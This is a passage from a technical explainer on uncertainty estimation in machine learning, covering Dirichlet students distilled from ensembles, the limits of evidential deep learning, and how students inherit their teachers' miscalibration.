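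Nemani and colleagues trained students on Amazon reviews alone and tested them on the other three datasets. The Dirichlet student was better than the prompt ensemble at telling new kinds of text from Amazon reviews, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.86 for YouTube comments. But it classed less of the uncertainty as epistemic. For YouTube comments, the epistemic part was 0.03 of 0.60 nats in the student and 0.08 of 0.25 in the ensemble. A user who searches for more information only when the epistemic part is high would search less often with the student.

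Calibration also suffered when Zhao and colleagues trained on general science questions and tested on college chemistry and physics. Their student's ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.137 on chemistry and 0.157 on physics. Its teacher's rose from 0.029 to 0.167 and 0.128, so the student largely reproduced the teacher's miscalibration.

### Dirichlet models trained without an ensemble

Evidential deep learning trains a Dirichlet model directly on labels, so it doesn't need an ensemble. However, labels provide information about the average probabilities but not about their spread. Parameters of 3 and 1 give "yes" a probability of 0.75, and so do 300 and 100. A loss that scores only the prediction is the same for both, so the developer has to add a penalty to determine how large α<sub>0</sub> should be.

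Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these methods learn. If η<sub>c</sub> is the true probability of option *c*, the ideal model outputs

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \nu\,\eta_c,$$

where the developer sets the constant ν through the strength of the penalty. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. For a fair coin toss, ν = 10 gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.040 nats and ν = 100 gives 0.005, however many tosses the model has seen. In experiments with image classifiers, the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it.

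Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared such models with a reference built by retraining an ordinary network on 100 fresh samples of the data. On a simple two-class problem, the evidential models' spread differed substantially from the reference at every sample size and depended on the penalty. The paper concludes that the scores can rank inputs but that their size has no quantitative meaning.

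These objections apply less to distilled students, which learn the spread of predictions from real ensemble members. Shen and colleagues recommend distillation for this reason. They trained several image classifiers on different subsets of the data and distilled them into one Dirichlet model, which was the best or nearly the best of the methods they compared at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers. Training it also took a lot of compute, because the ensemble has to be trained first.

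A student can still be well calibrated without reproducing its teacher's spread. Nemani and colleagues also fixed α<sub>0</sub> at five times the number of options, so the student could not vary its concentration between questions. With the Bayes-LoRA teacher, this lowered the ECE from 0.019 to 0.003 on film reviews and from 0.021 to 0.018 on YouTube comments, but raised it on the other two tasks.

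### Errors the student inherits

The distillation loss trains the student to match the ensemble, even when the ensemble is wrong. In the earlier example of five prompts for one overconfident model, a student that matched the pool exactly would have the same ECE of 0.18. Training the student to predict a Dirichlet distribution does not fix this. If the members give a wrong answer probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, the student learns a confidence of 0.95 with an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.001 nats, which makes the wrong answer look reliable.

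Semantic entropy probes have the same weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. Probes trained on correctness labels can learn to recognise such mistakes, but in Kossen and colleagues' tests they transferred less well to new tasks than semantic entropy probes did.

The developer can remove the shared overconfidence before distillation by fitting a temperature to the pool on labelled questions. In the five-prompt example, a student that copied the pool exactly would then have an ECE of 0.01. Mixing labels into the loss instead corrects only part of the error. If labels and the pool have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the student's confidence is 0.85 where the prompts agree, halfway between the pool's 0.95 and the true accuracy of 0.75. The image experiments showed that students do not copy their teachers exactly, so the student's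 calibration also needs checking on fresh labelled questions.
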